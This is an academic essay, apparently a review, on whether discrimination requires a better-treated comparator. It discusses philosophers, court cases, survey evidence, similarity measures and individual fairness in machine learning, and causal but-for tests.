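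The intrapersonal comparison also needs more detail before anyone can use it. If the employer with the all-female staff hires only women, the woman he fired would not have got the job had she been a man, so he could not have fired her. The tester has to suppose that a man holds her job and ask whether the employer would have kept him. That is a sensible supposition, but it is the tester's choice, because the fact that the woman lost her job doesn't determine what should stay the same in the imagined case.

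The philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen points out that comparison with other people is still useful as evidence. If an employer with a mixed staff fires women but never men, his record helps to show how he would have treated a particular woman if she had been a man. How much it shows depends on whether the men gave him similar reasons to fire them. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) similarly describes the comparator as an approximation of what would have happened to the complainant. On this view, a real male colleague matters because his treatment suggests how the woman would have been treated as a man.

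Gardner's examples therefore refute the claim that discrimination requires an actual person who is treated better, but not a definition that includes "or would treat", which Lippert-Rasmussen's formulation allows for.

### Stereotypes

The philosopher Julian Jonker thinks that hypothetical comparators fail too. In a later article, he says that nearly all philosophers, legal scholars and judges accept comparativism, his name for the view that discrimination necessarily involves differential treatment on the basis of a socially salient trait. He accepts that the usual test works in some cases about stereotypes. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a successful accountant with a hard manner was told that she might become a partner if she wore make-up and behaved more femininely. The firm had promoted similar employees, and would have promoted her if she had been a man.

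In *Discrimination at a Distance*, Jonker (2019) contrasts her with a cheerleader whose squad controls her dress, behaviour and social life. The cheerleader is not allowed to swear in public or discuss politics at dinner parties. If she and a player attend the same social event, she is responsible for not being a "temptation" to him. The squad has no male cheerleaders to compare her with, and the players are poor comparators because they do a different job, which might explain some of the rules.

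A court could imagine a male cheerleader for comparison, but Jonker doubts that this would help. The squad hires only women because of the same stereotypes that led to its rules. A squad that chose to hire men would probably have different attitudes to women, so its treatment of men would reveal little about the actual squad. If the squad's attitudes stayed the same and a man joined by accident, it might treat him as feminine and impose the same rules on him. The court would then find equal treatment, although sexism had produced the rules.

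This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single imagined man as the comparison. But the rule about social events already involves a comparison between real people. The cheerleader and the player both attend the event, but only she has to leave or be held responsible. Their different jobs don't obviously explain that. A tester could compare how the organisation divides this responsibility between them without assuming that their jobs are otherwise alike.

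Jonker's next example comes from the 1998 US Supreme Court case *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services*. On an all-male oil rig, several men abuse and sexually assault a colleague whose appearance and manner they associate with femininity. They might well have treated a woman just as badly, so comparing him with a hypothetical woman could suggest that his sex made no difference. Jonker points out that they don't treat all men badly, only the one who reminds them of women.

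A defender of the comparative conception could compare the victim with the other men on the rig, whom the abusers leave alone. The difference in treatment is large, but the trait that sets the victim apart is that he seems insufficiently masculine. Jonker objects that this description misses the real source of the abuse, the abusers' attitude to women. He is right that the comparison alone can't establish that the abuse is sex discrimination. But discrimination may still require a comparison, because a test can be necessary without being sufficient.

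### Discrimination by association

In another of Jonker's cases, a college fires a white basketball coach because it objects to his marriage to a Black woman. Under the usual test, a court would ask whether the college would have kept the coach if he were Black. It isn't clear whether the imagined coach's wife should still be Black, and a racist employer might mistreat a Black coach whatever his wife's race. The court could therefore find that the coach would have fared no better if he were Black, even though race plainly explains why he lost his job.

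The case looks easier if the tester changes the wife's race instead of the coach's. A white coach with a white wife would have kept his job. Jonker accepts this comparison but replies that it only shows different treatment of white men in different kinds of marriage. It leaves unexplained why this is racial discrimination, since referring to race is not always objectionable. For example, a director casting a film about a historical figure may take race into account. The reply shows again that a difference in treatment is not enough to establish its cause. The case is a weaker objection to the comparative conception, because it shows that the relevant trait can belong to someone other than the complainant. The definition can allow for that by referring to the trait of someone associated with the complainant.

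The treatment of gay employees raises a similar difficulty. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, alleged that his employer had fired him for being gay. American employment law lists sex but not sexual orientation, so he argued that this was sex discrimination. A federal appeals court agreed in 2018, and one of its main arguments relied on how he would have been treated as a woman. Jonker thinks this comparison is hard to evaluate. If Zarda had been a woman attracted to men, his employer would presumably not have objected. If he had been a woman attracted to women, the employer might still have fired him. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court used the first comparison and ruled for Zarda's side. That comparison gave a clear answer only because the court had chosen to hold attraction to men constant.

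Jonker also considers a Black woman whose colleagues harass her for being a Black woman. They harass Black men and white women too, in different ways. If a court changed only her race or only her sex, it would compare her with a white woman or a Black man, and neither comparison would necessarily show that she was treated worse. This is a good objection to testing one attribute at a time, but it doesn't rule out comparing her with a white man, who differs in both.

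#### Jonker's alternative

Jonker proposes asking whether the employer discriminated against the employee and whether a protected trait was a cause of that discrimination. This test amounts to the explanatory reading of "because of". In Zarda's case, Jonker says, a female Zarda might have suffered a different discriminatory act, but she would not have suffered this one. The coach's race was likewise a cause of his dismissal, because the employer objected to a marriage between a white man and a Black woman.

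This approach gives the result Jonker wants, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't say what makes an act discriminatory before anyone looks for its cause, so it needs a separate definition of discrimination. It also depends on how finely we distinguish acts. If firing a man and firing a woman for the same remark count as different acts, sex will appear to be a cause of almost every dismissal. Jonker admits that counterfactuals will probably be important to any full account of causation. His proposal may avoid comparing the complainant with a better-treated person, but a tester would still have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

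Jonker has a stronger case when he explains why discrimination is wrong. He calls it a vicarious wrong, meaning that one person bears the harm of someone's disregard for another. The coach loses his job because of his employer's contempt for Black people, so the employer may owe an apology to the coach's wife and to other Black people, as well as compensation to the coach. In more ordinary cases, too, the victim suffers as a representative of a group. Jonker thinks treating a person as a mere representative can be unfair without being unequal. A tester could measure exactly how much worse the coach fared than his colleagues without identifying everyone the employer had wronged.

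### Failing to treat people as equals

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, but she doesn't explain this wrong by comparing two individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, discusses her view as a form of pluralism, because she thinks there are several ways to fail to treat people as equals and any one of them is enough to make discrimination wrong.

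An act can subordinate people by giving them a lower social standing than others or helping to keep them there. It can restrict what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat one's sex, race or religion as a drawback. Or it can deny people a basic good, by which she means something they need to participate fully in society as equals.

These wrongs require different comparisons. Subordination is a relation between groups, so a tester would need to know how much power and respect each group has across society. If an employer fires a woman from his all-female staff, the tester wouldn't need to find a particular man whom he treated better. To identify a basic good, the tester would have to find out what full participation in that society requires, which depends partly on how other people live. The restriction of deliberative freedom seems to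 depend least on comparison. If a Muslim woman has to weigh every job application against the chance that an employer will object to her headscarf, she carries that burden even when nobody else applies. But if every applicant carried an equal burden, it would be harder to say that employers had failed to treat her as an equal.

Moreau's account suggests a complaint that Clara could make without comparing herself to a man with twelve papers. A tenure rule may force women who want children to treat motherhood as a threat to their careers. She would need evidence about how academics decide whether to have children and whether fathers face the same pressure. She would also have to show that the pressure is unfair, because many legitimate job requirements affect people's plans. This complaint could explain what was wrong with U's rule, if the rule was discriminatory, but it wouldn't settle whether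 the committee would have treated a man differently.

### What ordinary speakers think

Philosophers on both sides often say they are describing the ordinary concept of discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues tested these claims in the study of 2,024 Danes that Degn compared with her American study. The sample was representative of Denmark by sex, age, education and region. Each participant read one story about ethnicity and hiring at a school and another about gender and promotion in an organisation, and rated how far they agreed that each described discrimination.

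The researchers varied whether the story contained a better-treated comparator, whether the other person belonged to the same group as the rejected candidate, and whether the decision-maker belonged to that group. In the gender experiment, 1,014 people read a version with a comparator and 1,010 read one without. In both experiments, the comparator made people less likely to see discrimination, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

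Among people in the gender experiment whose story included a comparator, 510 read about one of the other sex and 504 about one of the same sex. As expected, those who read about a comparator of the other sex were more likely to call the decision discriminatory. The ethnicity experiment had the same pattern. Mentioning someone from the majority group had a similar effect, even when that person had not applied for the job.

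Degn and her colleagues considered several explanations. Participants may have assumed that every detail in a story was relevant, or filled in the gaps with their existing beliefs about discrimination. The researchers preferred the explanation that people are especially sensitive to any mention of a contrasting social group. That would account for the effect of the person who hadn't applied, but it doesn't fully explain why a comparator made people less likely to see discrimination. Perhaps a successful rival suggests that the employer simply chose someone better qualified. An employer who turns someone away may look more suspicious when no rival is mentioned.

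The results count against the idea that ordinary speakers insist on an actual comparator, but they may still use an imagined one. Someone who reads that a school rejected an immigrant may imagine what would have happened to a Danish applicant. The experiment didn't prevent this, and on Gardner's view it is a natural way to think about the school's reason.

The hypothesis that the researchers tested also differs from the philosophical claim. If comparison is a necessary condition of discrimination, then a case without it isn't discrimination. The researchers tested whether people were more likely to see discrimination in one story than in another, which Degn acknowledges is an imperfect translation of the claim. This difference also explains how the study could seem to support the claim that discrimination needs a better-treated person from a different group while undermining the claim that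 it needs a better-treated person at all. As strict requirements, the first can't hold if the second fails, because a better-treated person from a different group is still a better-treated person.

Many participants didn't think the stories described discrimination. The average rating was below 2.5 in five of the eight versions of the gender story and one of the eight versions of the ethnicity story, on a scale where 3 meant neither agreement nor disagreement. For some pairs of stories, then, "more likely to call it discrimination" means only that people rejected the description less firmly. Degn suggests that a comparator might be typical of discrimination without being necessary for it, much as flying is typical of birds. She also wonders whether interviews would work better than surveys for such a complicated question. Researchers at Aarhus University are now building on the study in *WP1*,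 a project on how ordinary people use the word "discrimination".

### When courts demand a comparator

The dispute matters in practice because many people can't find anyone suitable to compare themselves with. A firm may have only one chief accountant, and even people with the same title may do quite different work. In *Discrimination by Comparison* (2011), the American legal scholar Suzanne Goldberg argued that courts had come to rely on comparators so heavily that they rejected claims for lack of one. She thought the problem was worse for people whose claims involve stereotypes or several attributes at once, for much the same reasons that Jonker's cases are difficult.

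A court that rejects a claim because it lacks a comparator confuses a way of proving discrimination with part of its definition. A comparator can be very good evidence, but the lack of one may show only that the firm is small. If a firm fires its only chief accountant and her manager has written in an email that women can't handle money, the email is better evidence than most comparisons would be.

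Some critics think comparison does harm even when a comparator exists. *A typology of comparators and comparisons in EU equality law* argues that comparison seems objective but commits the law to a formal model of equality, and so encourages assimilation instead of inclusion. For example, to decide whether an employer has treated a disabled worker badly, a court may compare her with a worker who isn't disabled. That makes the non-disabled worker the norm, even if the workplace was designed around his needs. This is a reason to choose a different standard or to require adjustments for disabled workers, but it doesn't show that the court can recognise her disadvantage without any standard.

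#### Less favourable or unfavourable

Statutes against direct discrimination have traditionally forbidden "less favourable" treatment, a plainly comparative standard. Some reformers would forbid "unfavourable" treatment instead. Academics and legislators have commonly assumed that this change would remove the need for a comparator. *Direct Discrimination without a Comparator?* (Campbell and Smith, 2025) examines whether it would.

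The comparison might come back in two places. One is in deciding whether treatment is unfavourable, which requires some baseline. Dismissal is an easy case, because a worker who loses her job is clearly worse off than before, without any need to look at a colleague. A small pay rise is harder, because it is better than nothing but may seem unfavourable to someone who knows that everyone else got a larger one.

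The British case of *Williams v Trustees of Swansea University Pension and Assurance Scheme* (2018) shows how the choice of baseline can decide a claim. Williams had reduced his hours because of his disabilities before he retired early on health grounds. Part of his pension was based on his part-time salary, and he argued that this was unfavourable treatment, which British law allows some disability claims to challenge without a comparator. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he was entitled to the pension only because his disabilities prevented him from working, and that he would have had no immediate right to it if he had been able to work full-time. Williams compared his pension with the one he would have received on a full-time salary, while the court compared it with no pension.

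The words "because of" may also reintroduce a comparison. Dismissal is clearly unfavourable, but the worker still has to show that it was because of her sex. Her manager's email might show this. Without such evidence, she would naturally ask whether the firm would have dismissed a man, and a male colleague who kept his job after similar conduct would help to answer that. The new wording would therefore help people who have good evidence of the employer's reason but no comparator, though it would help much less with a claim that rests on a pattern of decisions.

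Legislators could avoid disputes over what is unfavourable by listing the forbidden actions, such as dismissing someone or refusing to hire them, as Australia's Fair Work Act 2009 arguably does. A list would settle the baseline for those actions in advance, but a court would still need to decide whether the employer acted because of a protected attribute.

### Testing without a comparator

A tester who can't find a comparator should begin with evidence that suits the motivational reading, such as minutes and emails. On Gardner's analysis, this is the most direct route, and it would work even if there were no one else to compare. However, such evidence is often missing.

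The tester can then look for partial comparisons. A woman who is the only chief accountant may have had a male predecessor, or her manager may have dealt with mistakes by men in other senior posts. None of these men matches her exactly, but each may help answer a particular question, such as how serious a mistake had to be before the manager fired someone. If the claim is about stereotypes, it may help to compare women who conform to the stereotype with women who don't. For discrimination by association, the tester should vary the attribute of the associated person, as with the basketball coach's wife.

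If the tester has to imagine a comparator, the report should state what stays the same and why. Trying more than one comparator also helps. If Zarda's employer would have kept a woman attracted to men but fired a woman attracted to women, the report should give both results and argue for relying on one of them. When an imagined change would transform the whole setting, as it might for the cheerleader, the answer may be little more than a guess. Examining who wrote the rules and what they hoped to achieve would then be more informative.

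Suppose every candidate for tenure in Clara's department has been a woman. The tester could still examine how U's committee has treated men in other departments, provided the committee applied the same rule to them. If it relaxed the rule for a man in chemistry with eleven papers, Clara would have useful evidence, although U might reply that chemists publish less. If the committee's minutes record a worry that she would have another child, she would have a strong case for direct discrimination even without a man to compare herself with. For her indirect claim, that the rule disadvantages mothers, she would have to look beyond her department to compare how the rule affects each sex.

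## Saying who counts as similar

To compare Clara with a man, we need to decide which men are similar to her. The traditional starting point, which goes back to Aristotle, is to treat likes alike and unlikes unalike. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) explains that Aristotle thought of this as a matter of proportion. If one person has twice as much as another of whatever a distribution ought to reward, her share should be twice as large.

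Weerts and colleagues connect each half of the formula to an idea of equality in EU law. Treating likes alike is formal equality, which underlies the ban on direct discrimination. Treating unlikes unalike underlies the ban on indirect discrimination, which can forbid an employer from applying the same rule to people in different positions. Lawyers often call this second idea substantive equality, because it requires decision-makers to make some allowance for people's unequal starting positions.

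The Court of Justice introduced indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a company that gave only full-time workers access to its pension scheme. The condition was the same for both sexes, so the company satisfied formal equality. But the Court reasoned that such a condition disadvantages women where many more women than men work part time, and that the employer then has to justify it.

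Neither half of the formula can be applied without a way of deciding who is alike. A part-time and a full-time worker are both employees, but they work different hours. *Equal Law in an Unequal World* quotes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who complained that the command to treat like cases alike entitles women to equal treatment mainly to the extent that they are the same as men. The formula is compatible with using men as the standard or using some other standard.

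### Westen's argument

Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this is because the formula has no content of its own. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. Equality means treating people alike if they are alike.
2. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect. No two people are, so the formula would apply to nobody.
3. It can't mean alike in at least one respect either. Any two people are, so everyone would have to receive the same treatment.
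4. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally.
5. Observation alone can't show which respects matter morally. That takes a standard for how to treat people with particular characteristics.
6. Anyone who has such a standard can apply it to each person directly. Everyone who meets it will then get the same treatment, so the instruction to treat likes alike adds nothing.

Westen concluded that lawyers and philosophers should stop using equality to justify their claims. He thought it confused them as well as being unnecessary.

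A police force with a minimum height for recruits, for example, can say that it treats men and women equally because it turns away short men too, while its critics can say that it treats them unequally because more women are short. According to Waldron's review of Westen's later book on equality, Westen thinks that both sides are arguing about whether height is a proper measure of who should join the police, and that once they settle this, no question about equality remains.

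### How much of the argument survives

*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) replied that Westen had proved only the obvious, that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky thinks we still need the concept because no other concept explains why different treatment matters. *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (Westen, 1983) answered that equality's emptiness is part of its meaning.

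Chemerinsky's reply describes well how a discrimination claim begins. A woman who learns that her employer promoted a man with a similar record has a reason to ask why, even if nobody has agreed on a complete standard for promotion. But equal treatment isn't always the right default when people are unsure whether two cases are alike. Waldron imagines a parent who finds a wrecked playroom, with clear evidence against three of the four children and mixed evidence against the fourth. Punishing all four would treat them equally but might punish an innocent child.

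In *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Burton applied Westen's argument against equality to the standards that Westen preferred. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but its wording doesn't settle whether hanging a state governor in effigy is speech, so a court has to ask whether the act is relevantly like criticising the governor in public. If equality is empty because people need something else to apply it, then rules are empty too. This weakens step 6, which assumes that someone can state the whole standard before making any comparisons. A tester may have to use clear cases to work out the standard and then use the standard to decide unclear ones. But Burton's argument doesn't show which cases are alike, so it doesn't affect step 5.

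Another reply, *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, points out that a single counterexample would refute a thesis as absolute as Westen's. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the usual formula is a tautology, but identifies a version that isn't, in which the fact that one person was treated a certain way is itself a reason to treat an identically situated person the same way.

Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, illustrates this with a parent who lets Emily have chocolate cake and then decides it was a mistake. Andy, who has the same claim to dessert, comes home later and asks for some. Neither child can find out what the other got. Peters suspects that many people would still see some reason to give Andy cake. He disagrees, because he thinks equal treatment for its own sake is no reason, although a parent might have other reasons, such as avoiding resentment. The legal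 scholar Kent Greenawalt replies that a child who resents unequal treatment feels wronged, and that this feeling isn't about consequences.

The cake example is relevant to claims in which the better-treated person benefited by mistake. Suppose U's rule requires fifteen papers, but the committee carelessly gives tenure to a man with eleven. The rule entitles neither him nor Clara to tenure, and only the principle that Peters rejects would make his good luck a reason to give her tenure. If the committee made the exception because he was a man, she would have a much stronger complaint, and it wouldn't depend on that principle.

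Waldron replies that equality can help people choose between standards. During Iraqi missile attacks, the Israeli government gave gas masks to its citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, saying there weren't enough. Waldron considers two other rules: giving priority to emergency workers, or to the people in most danger. People with a sealed room might have a 10 per cent chance of harm in a chemical attack and people without one a 50 per cent chance, so giving masks to the second group would make the risks more equal. The government could defend either of these rules, but not priority for citizens, by appealing to the interests of everyone it governs, including those who would go without a mask. Equal concern for everyone therefore rules out priority for citizens, though it doesn't settle which of the other two rules is better.

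Waldron accepts that Westen could restate this without the word "equal", as a principle that every human being is owed concern. But Waldron sees no reason to avoid the word, since people have long used it to deny that some human beings are worth more than others. Westen is right that nobody can deduce who is alike from the formula itself, though he is wrong if he means that ideas of equality can't help anyone decide. Someone designing a test may be able to use equal concern to exclude a few indefensible measures of similarity, but will usually be left with several that give different results.

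### From a formula to a distance

A tester has to make the choice in step 5 explicitly when writing down the similarity measure, *d*. In Álvarez and Ruggieri's standard test, two people count as similar if the distance between them, measured by *d*, is at most the threshold, *ε*.

Westen had also noticed the need for a threshold. Waldron illustrates it with two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance but one pound each on a grocer's scale. Whether they are equal in weight depends on how much precision the purpose requires.

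Álvarez and Ruggieri don't recommend a particular *d*. They say that a measure for screening job applicants might weight each skill, and that several stakeholders would have to agree on the weights. They also accept that similarity is circular in the way Westen described.

Suppose a university refuses to promote a woman who scores 12 for research output and 9 out of 10 for teaching. It also refuses man A, who scores 12 and 5, but promotes man B, who scores 16 and 9. A simple measure multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results:

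*d* = (output weight × difference in output) + (teaching weight × difference in teaching).

The woman differs from A by 4 points in teaching and from B by 4 points in output.

| Output weight | Teaching weight | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1 | B |

If output matters four times as much as teaching, the tester will compare her with A, who was not promoted either, and find no sign of discrimination. If teaching matters four times as much as output, the tester will use the same data but compare her with B, and find that the university promoted a similar man.

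The result also depends on the threshold, *ε*. If *ε* is 1, only the nearest man counts as similar under either of the unequal weightings. If it is 4, both men count, and the tester has two comparators with opposite outcomes. If it is 0.5, the woman has no comparator. The units can change the result too. If the university marked teaching out of 100 and the tester kept the weights at 1 and 0.25, the distance to A would rise from 1 to 10, and B would become the nearest man.

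A distance also doesn't show which person has the better record. A is a weaker candidate than the woman, so the university might have refused him even if it would have promoted a man with her scores. B is a stronger candidate, so his promotion doesn't show that the university would have promoted a man with her scores. A university that ignored sex and required a total of 22 points would have refused the woman, with 21, and A, with 17, and promoted B, with 25. But a university that required 20 points from men and 23 from women would have made the same decisions. A man with scores of 13 and 8 would help to distinguish the two, since only the second university would promote him.

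*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a different approach that forbids decision-makers to favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. This rule takes account of direction, but the tester still has to define "qualified". A man with 16 for output and 5 for teaching would rank above the woman if output counted four times as much as teaching, and below her if the weights were reversed. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) criticises work in this tradition for assuming that quality is easy to measure without error, even though people disagree about what quality is.

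### Individual fairness

Computer scientists have turned Aristotle's formula into a requirement that a decision-maker can follow from the start. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed what researchers now call individual fairness. It applies to a procedure, *M*, that gives each person a probability of each possible outcome. For any two people *x* and *y*, the procedure must satisfy

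*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

The left-hand side measures how differently the procedure treats the two people. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, *D* can be the difference between their chances of acceptance. The right-hand side is the distance between the two people, scaled to be close to 0 for very similar people and close to 1 for very different people. The more alike two people are, the closer their chances must be. Unlike Álvarez and Ruggieri's test, this condition has no cut-off and covers every pair of people, including two women or two men.

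Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from university admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, so the distance between them is only 0.01. An algorithm gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other, whose family is less wealthy, a 0.7 chance. The difference of 0.2 is far above the limit, so the algorithm is unfair to the less wealthy applicant by this definition.

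In the promotion example also, much depends on *d*, because changing its weights can double the woman's chance of promotion under the same requirement. For illustration, A's chance is 0.2 and B's is 0.7, and the distances in the table are divided by ten to fit the scale. If output counts four times as much as teaching, the woman's chance must be within 0.1 of A's and within 0.4 of B's, so it must be 0.3. If teaching counts four times as much as output, her chance must be within 0.4 of A's and within 0.1 of B's, so it must be 0.6.

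Dwork and colleagues knew that their framework depended on the measure of similarity, and they called justifying the assumption that such a measure is available one of the most challenging parts of their approach. The mathematics works equally well if the measure is bad. Ideally the measure would express the truth about who is similar for the task, but in practice it would probably be society's best approximation. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision.

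This makes individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness. In the admissions example, *d* ignores family wealth because someone has already judged it unfair to consider wealth. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, arguing that consistency is empty without a substantive idea of fairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that agreeing on the measure would seem to require solving a difficult fairness problem. These points are Westen's steps 4 and 5 applied to individual fairness.

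Individual fairness is also not enough to make a system fair. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that recommends rejecting everybody. It treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants could still complain. In other cases the requirement may be too strict. Fleisher reports an argument by Johnson and Jordan that treating like cases alike, understood in terms of distance, would rule out sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. It would also rule out a tenure rule that requires fifteen papers, because a researcher's chance of tenure jumps from zero to certainty with the fifteenth paper.

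The requirement still has uses. Suppose a university vets its white applicants carefully and picks the same proportion of Black applicants at random. Admission rates would be equal, but the procedure would violate individual fairness, because hard-working Black applicants would have no better chance than weak ones. Once people have agreed on *d*, they can also use a single pair of applicants to show that a procedure is unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of this kind. Fleisher seems right to conclude that the method is one tool among several.

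### Where the measure could come from

The simplest way to choose *d* is to use the decision-maker's own criteria. If U says that it considers only papers, it can hardly object to a *d* that counts only papers. But as Clara's case showed, such a test can't reveal anything wrong with the rule itself. Weerts and colleagues discuss employers who base a new recruit's pay on her previous salary, which tends to perpetuate the gender pay gap. A tester who compared only recruits with equal previous salaries could find that every employer paid men and women equally.

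Agreement among the people affected would be more independent, but they might not reach it. *Measurement and Fairness* calls similarity an essentially contested construct, meaning that people with different values understand it differently. Those who do agree may share the assumptions that the complainant disputes. For example, a department of men without caring responsibilities might sincerely agree that uninterrupted output is what makes two academics alike.

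Some researchers therefore try to work out the measure from people's judgments about particular cases, instead of asking them to choose weights. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) has a fair-minded human arbiter judge how similar people are to a few selected representatives, then uses those judgments to estimate distances between people the arbiter hasn't considered. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected judgments about COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and tried to infer the measures behind those judgments. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a similar approach with a regulator who can recognise unfairness without being able to define it.

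These methods fit Burton's view that people can compare cases before they can state a rule. Fleisher objects that arbiters may have implicit biases. Asking more arbiters would reduce random mistakes but not a bias that most of them share. If arbiters tend to see women's research as less serious, the measure will rate a woman as more similar to men with weaker records than she is.

Fleisher also doubts that a suitable number always exists. Suppose a committee can't decide between an outstanding researcher and an outstanding teacher. If the two were exactly tied, one extra paper should decide it for the researcher, but the committee may find the choice just as hard as before. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they can't be put on a common scale. If research and teaching are incommensurable, any pair of weights in the promotion example would be more precise than the values they represent.

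A tester could also estimate from earlier promotions how much weight the university gave to output and teaching. These weights would reflect what the university did, which may differ from what it said. But if earlier committees undervalued teaching because women did more of it, the estimated weight on teaching would be too low, and a woman who taught well would seem similar to men who taught badly. Fleisher's poster *What's fair about individual fairness* describes a system that learns an admissions committee's preference for white applicants. Racism at the university and in the job market makes the system's predictions of who will do well very accurate, so their accuracy doesn't justify the preference.

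Past judgments are safer to rely on when people can check them against independent evidence. Dwork and colleagues mention AALIM, a project that helps heart specialists diagnose patients by drawing on other doctors' opinions about similar patients. Later tests may show whether a diagnosis was right. A university has no comparable test of whether it promoted the right people, because promotion itself gives them better opportunities.

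The tester could instead argue each case separately, without a general measure. This allows for details that a formula would miss, such as an unusually difficult course or a year lost to illness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue this way about whether a prediction score must mean the same thing for different groups, so that people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome. In one of their examples, a recommendation system that violates this condition makes one group worse off and discriminates against it. In another, the violation isn't discriminatory because it leaves neither group worse off. They conclude that arguments from particular examples don't generalise. Álvarez and Ruggieri object mainly that arguing case by case would take too long when a test requires many comparators.

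Case-by-case argument also makes it easy to choose the standard after seeing the result. Waldron mentions the only redheaded guest at a party, who declares that redheads should always get extra cake. Similarly, a university's lawyer could start arguing that output matters only after learning that B had more of it than the woman, and her lawyer could do the same with teaching. If both sides cited earlier promotions, they would bring past practice back into the standard.

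A tester can limit this temptation by choosing the measure before looking at the outcomes and justifying the weights without referring to them. It also helps to try other defensible weights. In the promotion example, the tester should report that the nearest man changes once teaching counts for more than output. The university and the woman could then argue about how much good teaching should count towards promotion.

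## Turning "because of" into a causal question

A man with a record like the complainant's may have got the job for a reason the tester never measured, such as a better interview. To show that the employer rejected her because of her sex, the tester needs evidence about what caused the rejection. Courts and social scientists usually look for it by asking what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination*, a chapter of a report by the US National Research Council, asks what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), more strictly asks what would have happened if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

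The counterfactual model of discrimination compares two potential outcomes of a single decision: what the employer does if the candidate is a woman, *Y*(woman), and what the same employer does if the candidate is a man, *Y*(man). If the two differ, the candidate's sex affected the decision. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers estimate the average difference over many decisions. The *δ* in Álvarez and Ruggieri's test, the gap between the complainant's chances and the comparator's, is a good estimate of the effect of sex only if the complainant and comparator differ in nothing else that affects the decision.

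### The but-for test

Lawyers ask whether a person would have suffered the harm but for their race or sex. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, 2020) identifies *Manhart*, a 1978 US Supreme Court case, as the classic statement of this test for sex discrimination. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power charged its female employees more for their pensions because women live longer on average. Each woman would have paid less if she had been a man, so the policy failed what the Court called a "simple test".

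The but-for test goes wrong when there are two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose a garage owner decides to fire a mechanic because she is a woman. On the same day she wrecks a customer's car, and he fires everyone who does that. She would have lost her job over the car even if she had been a man, and for being a woman even if she had not wrecked the car. The test therefore implies that neither her sex nor the accident caused her dismissal, although nothing else did.

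American statutes treat such cases differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, applies if sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, cite this rule against Pearl's view that the direct causal effect of sex captures what Title VII forbids. But in *Comcast* (2020), the Supreme Court required people who sue under the older Civil Rights Act of 1866 to prove that they would not have suffered the loss but for their race. A Black contractor who lost a contract for two reasons, each sufficient on its own and one of them his race, would fail that test.

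Some philosophers revise the but-for test by asking whether a factor would have made a difference in a slightly altered situation. If the mechanic had not wrecked the car, her sex would have determined whether she kept her job, so it counts as a cause. The but-for test therefore fails as a definition of "because of" when there are two sufficient causes, but this doesn't refute the causal approach as a whole. A tester can avoid the problem by finding out how the owner treats women who haven't wrecked anything.

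### The missing identical person

Holding everything else the same may be hard, and Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that in the case of race it is impossible in principle. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Her objection concerns what the make-up changes. She doesn't rely on the argument, made by some statisticians, that race can't be a cause because nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop, since make-up or a different name on a form can get around that problem.

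She begins with the counterfactual model, in which a treatment effect compares the same person with and without a treatment. The treatment must therefore leave the person's other characteristics unchanged. A pill meets this requirement because a patient who swallows it keeps the same age and medical history. Race would meet it only if it were a detachable feature such as skin colour.

Kohler-Hausmann then brings in the constructivist theory of race, which she says most academics and judges claim to accept. On this theory, "Black" and "white" became racial categories through slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, which made skin colour significant. The categories also affect how people interpret a person's clothes, address or school. A tester can imagine a white man in the same hoodie on the same street as a Black man, but a police officer may not see the two as the same sort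 of person in other respects. So there is no counterpart who differs only in race.

Finally, she argues that "discrimination" is a thick concept, meaning that the word both describes an act and evaluates it. A measurement of the effect of race therefore cannot identify discrimination by itself. The tester also needs an account of the practices that make up the racial category, and a moral theory of how the police, for example, should treat people given those practices.

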